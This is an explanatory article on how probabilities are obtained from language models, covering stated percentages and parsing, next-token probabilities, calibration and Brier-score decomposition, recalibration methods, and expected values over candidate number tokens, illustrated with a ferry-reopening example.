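# Getting numerical probabilities from language models: stated numbers, token probabilities and trained output layers

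## What it means for a language model to give a probability

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. These probabilities are about words, but users often want other probabilities, such as the probability that a diagnosis is right, that a line of code has a bug, or that an event will happen by a certain date. Several methods can get such a probability from a model, and they often give different numbers.

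A single language model can give three different probabilities for the same question. Suppose the question is whether a closed ferry line will reopen by 1 March. When asked for a number, the model writes 70%. The probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word imply a 79% chance. A small extra layer, trained to turn the model's internal state into a probability, outputs 62%. It isn't obvious which of these, if any, should count as the model's actual estimate. To compare them, we need terms for how a model computes, what a probability can be about, and how to score a probability once the outcome is known.

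### From text to numbers

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how a model predicts the next token. The model turns each input token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector using information from other tokens. The vector at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. From the last hidden state, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be positive or negative, and a higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

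A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For a vocabulary of K tokens with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of token k is

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits 3 and 1. The first token's probability is 88% at T = 1, 73% at T = 2 and 98% at T = 0.5. Temperature changes how far apart the probabilities are, but not their order. To write text, the model's software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. A "70%" in a written reply is therefore also drawn at random, and a second run might produce "65%".

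*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) covers two uses of temperature. Users raise or lower it by hand to make generated text more or less varied, and statisticians fit it to labelled data to correct probabilities that are too high or too low.

### What the probability is about

For the ferry, 70% can be the probability that the line reopens or the probability that the model's own answer, "Yes", is correct. On a yes-or-no question each converts into the other, so 70% confidence in "Yes" means a 70% chance of reopening, and 70% confidence in "No" means a 30% chance. On other questions only one of them makes sense. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives the example of a model that answers "897" to 952 minus 55 and adds "61%". Since the subtraction has a fixed answer, the 61% can only be the probability that the model got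 it right.

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, note that a perfect system would answer every arithmetic question correctly with confidence 1.0, because any uncertainty about arithmetic comes from the model's ignorance. A perfect forecaster might still put the ferry at 70%, because the outcome depends partly on chance. To test models on this second kind of uncertainty, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, gave them a few facts about a respondent to a US census survey and asked questions such as whether that person earned more than $50,000. People who share those facts can have different incomes, so the best possible predictor often has to give an intermediate probability. A quiz with one right answer per question can't test whether a model can do this.

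Next-token probabilities measure something different, namely how likely a given word is to come next in a text. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, show how this can differ from the chance of an event, using the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that only continues text will reflect how often people write "heads", which need not be 60%. A model optimized to predict correctly as often as possible should always answer "heads", and its probability for that token should go to 1. Only a model that reports the chance explicitly should give 60%. Wagner and Abend conclude that token probabilities should not be used as event probabilities, and that much of what other researchers call overconfidence is a category error. Lin and colleagues make the related point that a nearly certain claim can have many possible wordings, each with a low probability.

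This argument about what training pushes a number towards is a good one, but it doesn't settle how useful the number is. If events have happened 79% of the time when the corresponding token had a probability of 79%, a forecaster can use the token probabilities, whatever the training was for. Wagner and Abend grant that explicitly reported probabilities are often poor, so the usefulness of either kind has to be measured.

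Dai and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about the probability itself. They describe a forecast as a distribution over possible event probabilities. Two of their examples both average 0.6, but one has a standard deviation of about 0.07 and the other 0.2, so the second is less certain about the probability. Reporting only "60%" hides this difference. Training on a single yes-or-no outcome doesn't distinguish the two forecasts either, because the usual loss depends only on the average.

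### Scoring the forecasts

If the ferry reopens, the squared distances from 1 are 0.09 for the 70% forecast, 0.04 for 79% and 0.14 for 62%. If it stays shut, the squared distances from 0 are 0.49, 0.62 and 0.38, and the ranking reverses. A reader can learn almost nothing from one outcome about which method to trust, so all the standard measures need many questions with known answers.

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Formally, for every value r that the forecasts take,

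P(event happens | forecast = r) = r

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts n forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the actual frequency, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |frequency in bin m − average forecast in bin m|

The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower values are better for both the Brier score and the binned measure.

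The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate true cases from false ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged.

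Accuracy is too coarse a measure for judging probabilities. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), an event has a true probability of 0.6, Alice forecasts 0.6 and Bob forecasts 1. Both give the event a probability above 0.5, so both are right 60% of the time, but Alice has a better expected Brier score, 0.24 compared with Bob's 0.40. Yet developers mostly publish accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

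### A worked example

Suppose six of ten yes-or-no questions turn out true. A forecaster who gives 0.8 every time scores 0.04 on each of the six and 0.64 on each of the other four, for an average, or Brier score, of 0.28. A forecaster who gives 0.6 every time scores 0.24. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the events happened, but they don't distinguish one question from another. A third forecaster gives 0.8 to five questions, four of which come true, and 0.4 to the other five, two of which come true. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, and they get a better score of 0.20.

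The Brier score rewards the right things here for a reason that takes two lines to show. Let q be the true probability of an event and p the number someone reports. The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on the report, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability, or their honest estimate of it. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) is the standard treatment. Absolute error, |p − y|, isn't strictly proper. Under it, a forecaster who believes the ferry has a 70% chance expects a loss of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 from reporting 1, so the score rewards exaggeration. Logarithmic loss, which is −ln p when the event happens and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't,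 is strictly proper, like the Brier score. ECE isn't strictly proper, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can push it towards zero by giving the overall average every time.

The same two lines also take the Brier score apart. Group together all cases with the same forecast and let q stand for the frequency of true outcomes in each group. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works through the rest of the algebra, which ends in

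Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average of (p − q)² across the groups, weighted by group size. It measures how far the forecasts are from the frequencies, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average of (q − ȳ)², weighted the same way, where ȳ is the frequency over all cases. It is higher when the forecasts sort the questions into groups with different frequencies. Uncertainty is ȳ(1 − ȳ), which depends on the questions and not on the forecaster.

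| Forecasts | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 or 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Allan Murphy published this split in 1973 for weather forecasts. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses the uncertainty term as a benchmark. That term equals the score of someone who always forecasts the average, so a useful forecast must score lower, which requires more resolution than reliability error. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score splits in the same way, so the split doesn't depend on squaring the errors.

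Real models can behave much like the "always 0.6" forecaster. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared ways of measuring confidence on 842 questions put to Qwen2.5 models. One was the confidence the model put into words, adjusted on labelled data, and another was agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. The worded confidence had about half the ECE (0.033 against 0.068, where lower is better). But it clustered near the models' overall success rate of 28%, and its resolution was half that of sample agreement (0.032 against 0.064, where higher is better). Sample agreement also had the lower, and therefore better, Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), so choosing by ECE alone would have meant picking the worse signal.

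### Recalibration

Poor calibration is often cheap to repair. Recalibration means taking cases with known outcomes, fitting a simple curve from raw scores to better probabilities, and applying the curve to new cases. The model itself stays as it is. The best-known version is Platt scaling. It takes a raw score z and returns

q = σ(az + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The analyst chooses a and b to minimise logarithmic loss on the labelled cases. If the model gives a probability p instead of a logit, z can be the log-odds of p, ln(p / (1 − p)).

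This method can correct the forecaster who always gave 0.8. The log-odds of 0.8 are 1.39, so the curve with a = 1 and b = −0.98 maps 0.8 to 0.6. This removes the reliability error and lowers the Brier score from 0.28 to 0.24. The curve can't lower the score further, because every question still gets the same forecast.

That limit applies whenever a is positive. The curve then always rises, so recalibration keeps the cases in the same order and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Temperature scaling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as Platt scaling with b = 0, also preserves the ranking, but it is less flexible for yes-or-no questions. Dividing a positive logit by a positive temperature leaves it positive, so temperature alone can't bring a forecast of 0.8 below 0.5, even if only four in ten such events happen. Platt scaling can lower the forecast that far by using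 the shift b.

The fit can go badly wrong when there are few labelled cases. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model gets all of them right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every later prediction into a certainty. The guarantee about ranking also holds only if the same strictly rising curve is used for all cases. When Ghosh and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each combination of model and benchmark, the pooled correlation between worded confidence and a signal read from hidden states rose from 0.09 to 0.83. They attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty between the combinations.

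Methods that replace a smooth curve with steps can make predictions much worse, because they give the same value to cases that used to differ. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) tested this on image classifiers with 100 categories. Sorting each category's scores into bins and replacing each score with its bin's frequency cut the calibration error by more than 90%, but it also cut accuracy from 78% to 48% and more than doubled the Brier score. A smoothed version of isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve without assuming its shape, improved calibration and left discrimination intact. Although the test used images, the arithmetic is the same for language models.

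### What "interpretable" means here

Here, a number is interpretable if a person can tell what it refers to and what produced it. Good calibration doesn't guarantee either. Even if a model's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, someone reading "70%" about the ferry may not know whether the number refers to the chance of reopening or to the model's confidence in its own reply. They also can't tell whether it came from the repair schedule in the prompt, from how often closed ferry lines reopen, or from a habit of writing round numbers after such questions. Conversely, anyone with access to the logits can retrace the softmax calculation behind the 79% exactly, but the calculation doesn't show what the number has to do with ferries.

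Keeling and Street think that researchers who describe these numbers as a model's degrees of belief generally mean it literally. They find it plausible, though unproven, that models have degrees of belief, and mostly doubt whether the methods for getting the numbers measure them. A written number is one random draw among several the model could have produced. Token probabilities apply to strings of text rather than to claims, which are what beliefs are about. The spread of repeated answers depends on a temperature that the user picks, although Keeling and Street suggest that the setting used in training, usually 1, is a non-arbitrary choice. A good track record wouldn't remove these doubts because, as Lin and colleagues observe, a model could be well calibrated simply by imitating a person who is.

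## Asking for a number in words and parsing the reply

The most direct way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. The model writes a reply, and a program called a parser turns it into a number. *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (2024) defines a parser as a function that takes any text the model might produce and returns a value between 0 and 1. Parsing is trivial when the reply is "70%", but many replies are less tidy, and the rules for handling them can change the results a lot.

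### The prompt and the reply

A typical prompt describes the event, gives the deadline and specifies a format for the answer. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) has the model write "Forecast: X%". Wilson and Bash, of the forecasting site Metaculus, published a template that has the model give its reasons first and finish with "Probability: ZZ%". A short program can then find the word "Probability" and take the number after it.

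If a question has several possible answers, the researcher also has to decide how many numbers to ask for. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, compared asking for one answer with its probability, the top two guesses with a probability for each (which may add up to more than 100%), and a probability for every answer, with an instruction to make them add up to 1. On three multiple-choice tests, GPT-4.1's Brier score was 0.263 with one number, 0.197 with two guesses and 0.163 with the full distribution. The ferry question has only two answers, so one number is enough.

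The model can give its number straight away or reason first. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a system for each in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, which tests whether a model's forecasts fit together logically, for example whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. This required usable numbers from thousands of replies. Their Basic Forecaster asks only for a number between 0 and 1, and a software library forces the output into a data structure with a field for the probability.

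Their other forecaster works in two steps. The main model writes out its reasoning and a probability in ordinary text, with instructions not to worry about exact formatting. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then extracts the probability and summarizes the reasoning. Paleka and colleagues split the work because they were concerned that strict output formats make models reason worse, an effect that earlier studies have documented, according to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026). Their prompt for the reasoning step also tells the model to give a small probability if it thinks NO is unlikely, which is backwards. The models may well have followed the intended meaning, but a parser would not catch such a mistake.

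Reasoning first can also change the number. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts from Google's PaLM 2 for the same events with and without a written rationale. The probabilities were consistently higher with a rationale. Most of the events didn't happen, so higher probabilities tended to score worse regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

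### Extracting the number

The simplest parser is a fixed pattern, such as "the number after the word Probability". It gives the same result every time, but it fails when the model words its answer differently. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens on ordinary test questions, using answers that people had labelled by hand. The best set of fixed patterns extracted the right answer from 74% of replies, compared with 93% for a small model trained for the job. On one set of maths problems, Llama 3 8B scored 80.3%, 77.0% or 2.2% depending on which evaluation software extracted its answers. The 2.2% clearly reflects the parser more than the model's maths. These replies contained answers rather than probabilities, but the extraction problem is much the same.

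A second model, which Pratt and colleagues also used, can handle wordings that nobody planned for, but it makes different kinds of mistakes. If its output format allows only a number, it has to produce one even when the reply contains none. The extractor that Yu and colleagues trained can return "No valid answer", and a parser for probabilities needs the same option.

Here are some replies that a parser might meet on the ferry question:

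| Reply | Difficulty | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| "Closed lines reopen on time in 40% of cases, but repairs are ahead of schedule, so 70%." | Several numbers | 40% or 70% |
| "60 to 75%" | A range | 60%, 67.5% or 75% |
| "3 to 1 in favour" | Odds | 75%, or 3% if the parser takes the first number |
| "0.7", after a request for a percentage | Scale | 70% or 0.7% |
| "I can't predict this." | Refusal | No number, or 50% |
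| "It's likely to reopen." | A phrase | Depends on the number assigned to "likely" |

Some prompts ask for several numbers, so replies often contain more than one. One prompt in *ForecastBench* (2024), a forecasting benchmark, has the model give an initial probability, odds, the odds converted to a probability, and a final probability between asterisks. One of Pratt and colleagues' prompts asks for the probability that the event ever happens and the probability that it happens by the deadline, and only the second number answers the question. Taking the last number in the reply works in both cases, but it fails if the model adds a remark such as "I'd say 50% if the repairs slip" after its answer.

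Odds are easy to convert once the parser recognises them. Odds of a to b in favour mean a probability of a/(a + b), so 3 to 1 in favour is 75% and 3 to 1 against is 25%.

Scale errors do the most damage. "0.7%" means 7 in 1,000, but a bare "0.7" probably means 70%, and "1" could mean 1% or certainty. If the true chance is 70%, misreading a reply of "0.7" as 0.7% adds (0.7 − 0.007)², or about 0.48, to the expected Brier score for that question. One such error in every hundred replies would raise the average score by about 0.005.

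Researchers can make a related mistake after parsing by applying temperature scaling, which works on logits, directly to the stated probabilities. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with two possible labels, softmax squeezes every probability into the range from 27% to 73% before any scaling begins. On film reviews, the fitted temperature was 0.31, which normally makes probabilities more extreme, even though the model's stated probabilities were already too extreme. Taking logarithms of the probabilities first avoids the problem.

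### When parsing fails

Dropping replies that don't parse is safe only if the failures have nothing to do with the questions. Suppose a model's average Brier score would be 0.10 on 80 easy questions and 0.22 on 20 hard ones if every reply parsed, for an overall score of 0.124. If half of the replies to the hard questions don't parse and the researcher drops them, the score improves to 0.113 although the forecasts are no better. Replacing the missing forecasts with 0.5 gives 0.127.

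Wang, Szarvas and colleagues could not parse some replies because the models refused to judge the emotion in a text or added words that broke the parser. They reran the prompts several times and dropped the cases that still failed. On one dataset this left 2,967 test cases for Claude 2 but 2,932 for Mixtral, so they also compared the models on the 2,929 cases that all of them had answered. This made little difference because so few replies were missing, and Claude 2's accuracy went from 73.6% to 74.0%.

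Other researchers substitute a default value when they can't parse a reply. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) uses 0.5. This substitution can distort a comparison too. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested whether a forecasting agent does better when it keeps a running summary of its evidence and current probability. With the model Kimi K2.5, the agent submitted a forecast on 82.4% of market questions with the summary and on only 6.2% without it. When a run failed, the agent with the summary kept its latest intermediate forecast, while the agent without it was scored as 0.5. The summary appeared to help a lot, but Murphy left the result out because it mixed better forecasting with better recovery from failure.

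The simplest protection is to publish the failure rate next to the score, as *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) does in a separate column. Readers can then see when a good score might come from missing replies.

To check the parser, someone has to read a sample of replies, write down the number a careful reader would take from each, and compare those numbers with the parser's output. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) did this for 500 replies from different tasks and model families. The parser extracted an answer from 98.7% of them and had a false positive rate of 0.9%. Almost half of the failures were replies with several contradictory answers. The paper excludes failures from its accuracy figures because it attributes them to the model rather than the parser. That seems to be a reason to count them, since a user can't use a reply that contradicts itself.

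The choice of agreement measure also matters when checking a parser. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, uses correlation to check fixed patterns and a second model against 1,200 human judgements of whether an answer was right. Correlation is reasonable for right-or-wrong labels, but with probabilities it would miss a parser that divided every number by 100, because the correlation would still be perfect. The share of exact matches and the average size of the error would both reveal the problem.

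### Putting numbers on "likely"

If a reply contains a word such as "likely" instead of a number, a parser can look the word up in a fixed table or pass it to a second model. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested which numbers models assign to such words. They gave 19 models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, ten times for each expression. A second version of the prompt also asked for a short explanation. They compared the models' numbers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

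On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people do, and their ratings for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were close to people's. They tended to rate the other words higher. "Possible" differed most, at about 51 compared with 37 for people, and it also varied most between models. The upward shift was about two points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", though with only 19 models this difference could be due to chance. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore picture a lower probability than the model assigns to the word.

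Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent from run to run but increased the differences between models. It also caused some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale and once gave "impossible" a probability of 90%. GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% after estimating how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

Petridis and colleagues then tested each model's consistency. They gave it a number, asked for a word to describe it, and in a separate query asked which number that word stood for. They repeated this 150 times per model and measured the error as the distance between the first number and the last. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25. A model that uses only k different numbers has an expected error of at least about 25/k.

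GPT-5.5 used 15 numbers, so its minimum error was 1.7, and its actual error was 4.5. Four models did worse than always answering 50: GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen 14B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Mistral's results were no better than chance. Smaller models generally did worse, and researchers often choose a small, cheap model as the parser. Paleka and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which had an average error of 12.8 points. But their prompt asked for a number, so the parser should rarely have had to interpret a word.

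The study used a single wording for each prompt and presented the words without context. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models give the same phrase a higher number when it describes a statement the model itself rates as true. If a second model converts "the ferry is likely to reopen" into a number, that number may therefore partly reflect the model's own estimate of whether the ferry will reopen. A fixed table avoids this but gives "likely" the same number in every context.

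### One reply is one draw

Because the model samples its text, a stated probability is one draw from the numbers it might write. If the model reasons first, the reasoning also varies from run to run and can take the number with it. Suppose five runs on the ferry question give 70%, 70%, 75%, 60% and "likely". The average depends on what the parser does with the last reply:

| Treatment of "likely" | Mean | Median |
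|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 68.75% | 70% |
| Count it as 75% | 70% | 70% |
| Count it as 50% | 65% | 70% |
| Record the failure as 0 | 55% | 70% |

The mean of the same replies ranges from 55% to 70%, depending on how the parser reads them. The median stays at 70%, so it protects against one misread reply in five, but not against a parser that misreads most replies in the same way.

Averaging improves the expected Brier score for a simple reason. Suppose the numbers a model might write have mean m and variance v. For an outcome y, the expected score is

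one reply: (m − y)² + v
average of K independent replies: (m − y)² + v/K

Averaging the model's replies reduces only the error that comes from random variation. If the replies are too high on average, averaging more of them won't correct that.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with the search service Perplexity lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. If the runs were independent, the formula implies that forecasts for the same question typically varied by about 10 percentage points around their mean. Averaging also made the forecasts more consistent, cutting by 76% the squared error in how the probabilities of a question and its negation added up. The drop in Brier score is only about twice the increase that the scale error described earlier would cause if it affected one reply in a hundred.

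The method used to average several forecasts seems to matter little. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the mean of ten forecasts scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and the mean without the highest and lowest forecasts 0.1142. All three were much better than a single forecast picked at random. Murphy found a small further gain from averaging log-odds and converting the result back to a probability. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, taking the median of five replies generally improved the scores but changed how some training methods ranked, so the method that scores best on single replies can differ from the one that scores best on medians.

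Averaging replies does little unless the replies vary. Pratt and colleagues averaged eight replies at a temperature of 0.01. If two tokens have probabilities of 51.2% and 48.8% at a temperature of 1, the model will pick the first more than 99% of the time at 0.01. Eight such replies will mostly repeat the model's most likely number, which can differ noticeably from the average of the numbers it would write at a temperature of 1.

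### Why researchers ask for a number

Stated probabilities require only text, so they work with commercial models whose token probabilities and hidden states aren't available. The same method also works after a long chain of reasoning or a web search, or when the instructions change. Pratt and colleagues considered scoring candidate tokens such as "5%" and "10%", and also training an extra layer, but found written numbers the most straightforward and flexible. They worried that token scores would favour 10% over 11% because people write it more often. Written numbers have the same problem, since the model draws them from the same token probabilities, and they too cluster on round values.

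A stated number can also refer to a claim however the model words it, so a model can attach 70% to "the ferry will be back by March" or to "service resumes before 1 March". The model can give reasons with the number. If the reason is that repairs are ahead of schedule, a reader can check the schedule, though it takes other evidence to show that this reason led the model to write 70%.

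## Reading the probabilities of candidate tokens

A written "70%" is one draw from the model's distribution over possible answers. A researcher who can see that distribution can look up the probabilities of a few relevant tokens, such as "Yes" and "No" or the numbers from 0 to 100, and calculate an estimate from them. Interfaces usually report logprobs, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities, as Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains. A logprob of −0.60 therefore means a probability of exp(−0.60), or about 55%.

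### The probability of the answer

The simplest method scores the words of the answer itself. Suppose the prompt asks whether the ferry line will reopen by 1 March and tells the model to answer "Yes" or "No". The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 and "No" a probability of 0.15. Dividing by their total gives

P(reopens) = p("Yes") / [p("Yes") + p("No")] = 0.55 / 0.70 ≈ 0.79

This calculation discards the other 0.30 of the probability. Some of it may belong to variants such as "yes" or "YES", which the researcher can add to the total for "Yes". The rest may belong to "Probably", or to the first word of a refusal. Dividing by 0.70 assumes that the discarded replies would split between yes and no in the same proportions as the counted ones. The estimate would be 85% if they all meant yes and 55% if they all meant no. A large discarded share is therefore a reason to distrust the 79%.

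Most answers are longer than one token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

p(answer) = p(w₁ | question) × p(w₂ | question, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | question, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This product shrinks with length. An answer of ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total probability of only 0.35. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead:

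normalised score = exp[(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

For the ten-token answer this gives 0.9 again. The normalised score isn't a probability, though. Suppose a model can give only two answers, one with a single token of probability 0.4 and one with two tokens of probabilities 0.6 and 1. The products, 0.4 and 0.6, add up to 1. The normalised scores are 0.4 and 0.77, which add up to 1.17.

Normalising can also hide a low probability in the part of the answer that matters. If nine words of a sentence have a probability of 0.99 each and the tenth, a date, has a probability of 0.3, the sentence scores 0.88. The 0.3 is more useful for judging whether the date is right.

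Different wordings of the same answer also split its probability. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They avoided this problem by listing the possible answers with letters and reading the probability of each letter.

### Asking whether an answer is true

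The largest of their models, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests when the options were lettered. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But a model can do well on such a test just by comparing the options. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and the model chose the new option too rarely. Solved examples in the prompt didn't fix this.

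They therefore had the model judge one answer at a time. The prompt repeats the question, gives a proposed answer, asks whether it is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and ends just before the model would pick a letter. The researcher reads the probabilities of the two options. Scaled to add up to 1, they give

P(True) = p("(A)") / [p("(A)") + p("(B)")]

Because the claim is now in the prompt, the model no longer splits probability among different ways of wording it. The method also works without a preset list of answers, because the model can generate an answer and then evaluate it.

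Kadavath and colleagues first had the models judge answers that people had written, a mix of correct ones and randomly chosen wrong ones. The 52-billion-parameter model was again well calibrated, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. They then had the models judge their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, maths word problems, programming tasks and a passage-completion test. This was harder, and with no solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding up to 20 examples improved calibration much more than it improved the separation of right from wrong answers.

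One likely reason for the difficulty is that a model seldom writes an answer that it would easily classify as wrong, so the mistakes left to judge are the plausible ones. Consistent with this, answers written by smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge.

The researchers got better results by showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them. If the question is who the third US president was, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and three other names once each, and the prompt asks whether James Monroe is right. This helped on all the short-answer tasks, but less on code and maths solutions. Combining the list with 20 solved examples produced the best Brier scores. The list also shows the model how often it gave each answer, so part of the gain may come from agreement among samples rather than from better judgement of the answer in question.

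For the largest models, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than their answers overall. This gap grew with model size, so larger models improved more at checking answers than at producing them.

These results come mainly from models that had only learned to continue text. Post-trained models looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. The correction divides the log-odds by 2.5, which would lower the ferry's 79% to 63%.

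P(True) also allows a consistency check on yes-or-no questions. The researcher can propose "Yes, it will reopen" in one prompt and "No, it won't" in another. The two values of P(True) don't have to add up to 1. If they are 0.74 and 0.38, the first implies a 74% chance of reopening and the second implies 62%. The 12-point difference comes entirely from how the researcher put the question.

### Candidate percentages and the expected number

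The candidates can also be the numbers the model might write, rather than words such as "Yes". In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) had models give an answer followed by "Confidence:" and a percentage. They took the logits of the tokens "0" to "100" at the point where the number begins and applied softmax to those alone, which gives probabilities q₀ to q₁₀₀ that add up to 1.

The expected number is the average of the candidates, weighted by these probabilities: 0 × q₀ + 1 × q₁ + … + 100 × q₁₀₀. Suppose that on the ferry question only four numbers have a noticeable probability:

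| Candidate | Token probability | Divided by 0.90 | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.111 | 6.7 |
| 70 | 0.45 | 0.500 | 35.0 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 0.278 | 22.2 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.111 | 10.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 1 | 73.9 |

The most likely value is 70, but the expected number is 73.9, because the model assigns more probability to numbers above 70 than to numbers below it. A parser that reads a single reply would most often return 70 and could never return 73.9.

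As with "Yes" and "No", some probability is missing, in this case 0.10. It could belong to other numbers, such as 65 or 75, which should count towards the average. It could also belong to "about" or "between", with the number coming later, to the start of a refusal, or to the "0" of "0.7" from a model using the wrong scale. The researcher can still calculate limits on the average, which would be 66.5 if all of the missing 0.10 stood for a forecast of 0 and 76.5 if it all stood for 100.

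When the model writes its number without reasoning first, repeated replies at a temperature of 1 are draws from this distribution. Their average approaches 73.9 as the number of replies grows, if the parser drops replies without a number. Single replies have a standard deviation of 8.3 points, so the average of ten would typically be off by 2.6 points. Reading the token probabilities once avoids this sampling noise.

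Training can change the 8.3-point spread for reasons unrelated to the model's uncertainty about the probability. Li and colleagues trained models with a version of the Brier score that averages the squared error over all the numbers a model might write. The variance of those numbers adds to the loss, as it does to the expected score of a single reply. Li and colleagues prove that a model therefore minimizes the loss by putting all its probability on the number closest to the true chance. A model that had fully learned this would show no spread, even on a question where the evidence for any exact percentage was weak.

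### Numbers made of several tokens

The softmax over 101 candidates works only if each number is a single token. Some models split "95" into "9" and "5", so the tokens at the first position give only the first digit. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, propose a formula for this case, which they call verbalization logprobs. It adds up the expected tens digit and the expected units digit:

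expected number ≈ Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Both sums run from d = 0 to 9. Merdjanovska and colleagues wanted a finer scale than the one models use in writing. On a set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B wrote only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its replies gave 95%. The formula produced 630 different values from the same replies, and these also ranked the cases somewhat better.

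It is an approximation because the units digit depends on the tens digit. Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3. After 9 the model always writes 5, and after 8 it always writes 0, so its only possible numbers are 95 and 80. The exact average is

0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 80 = 90.5

An interface normally returns probabilities only along the path that the model actually took. If the model wrote 95, the researcher sees the probabilities of both tens digits, but sees the units digit only as it follows a 9:

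(0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80) + 5 = 92

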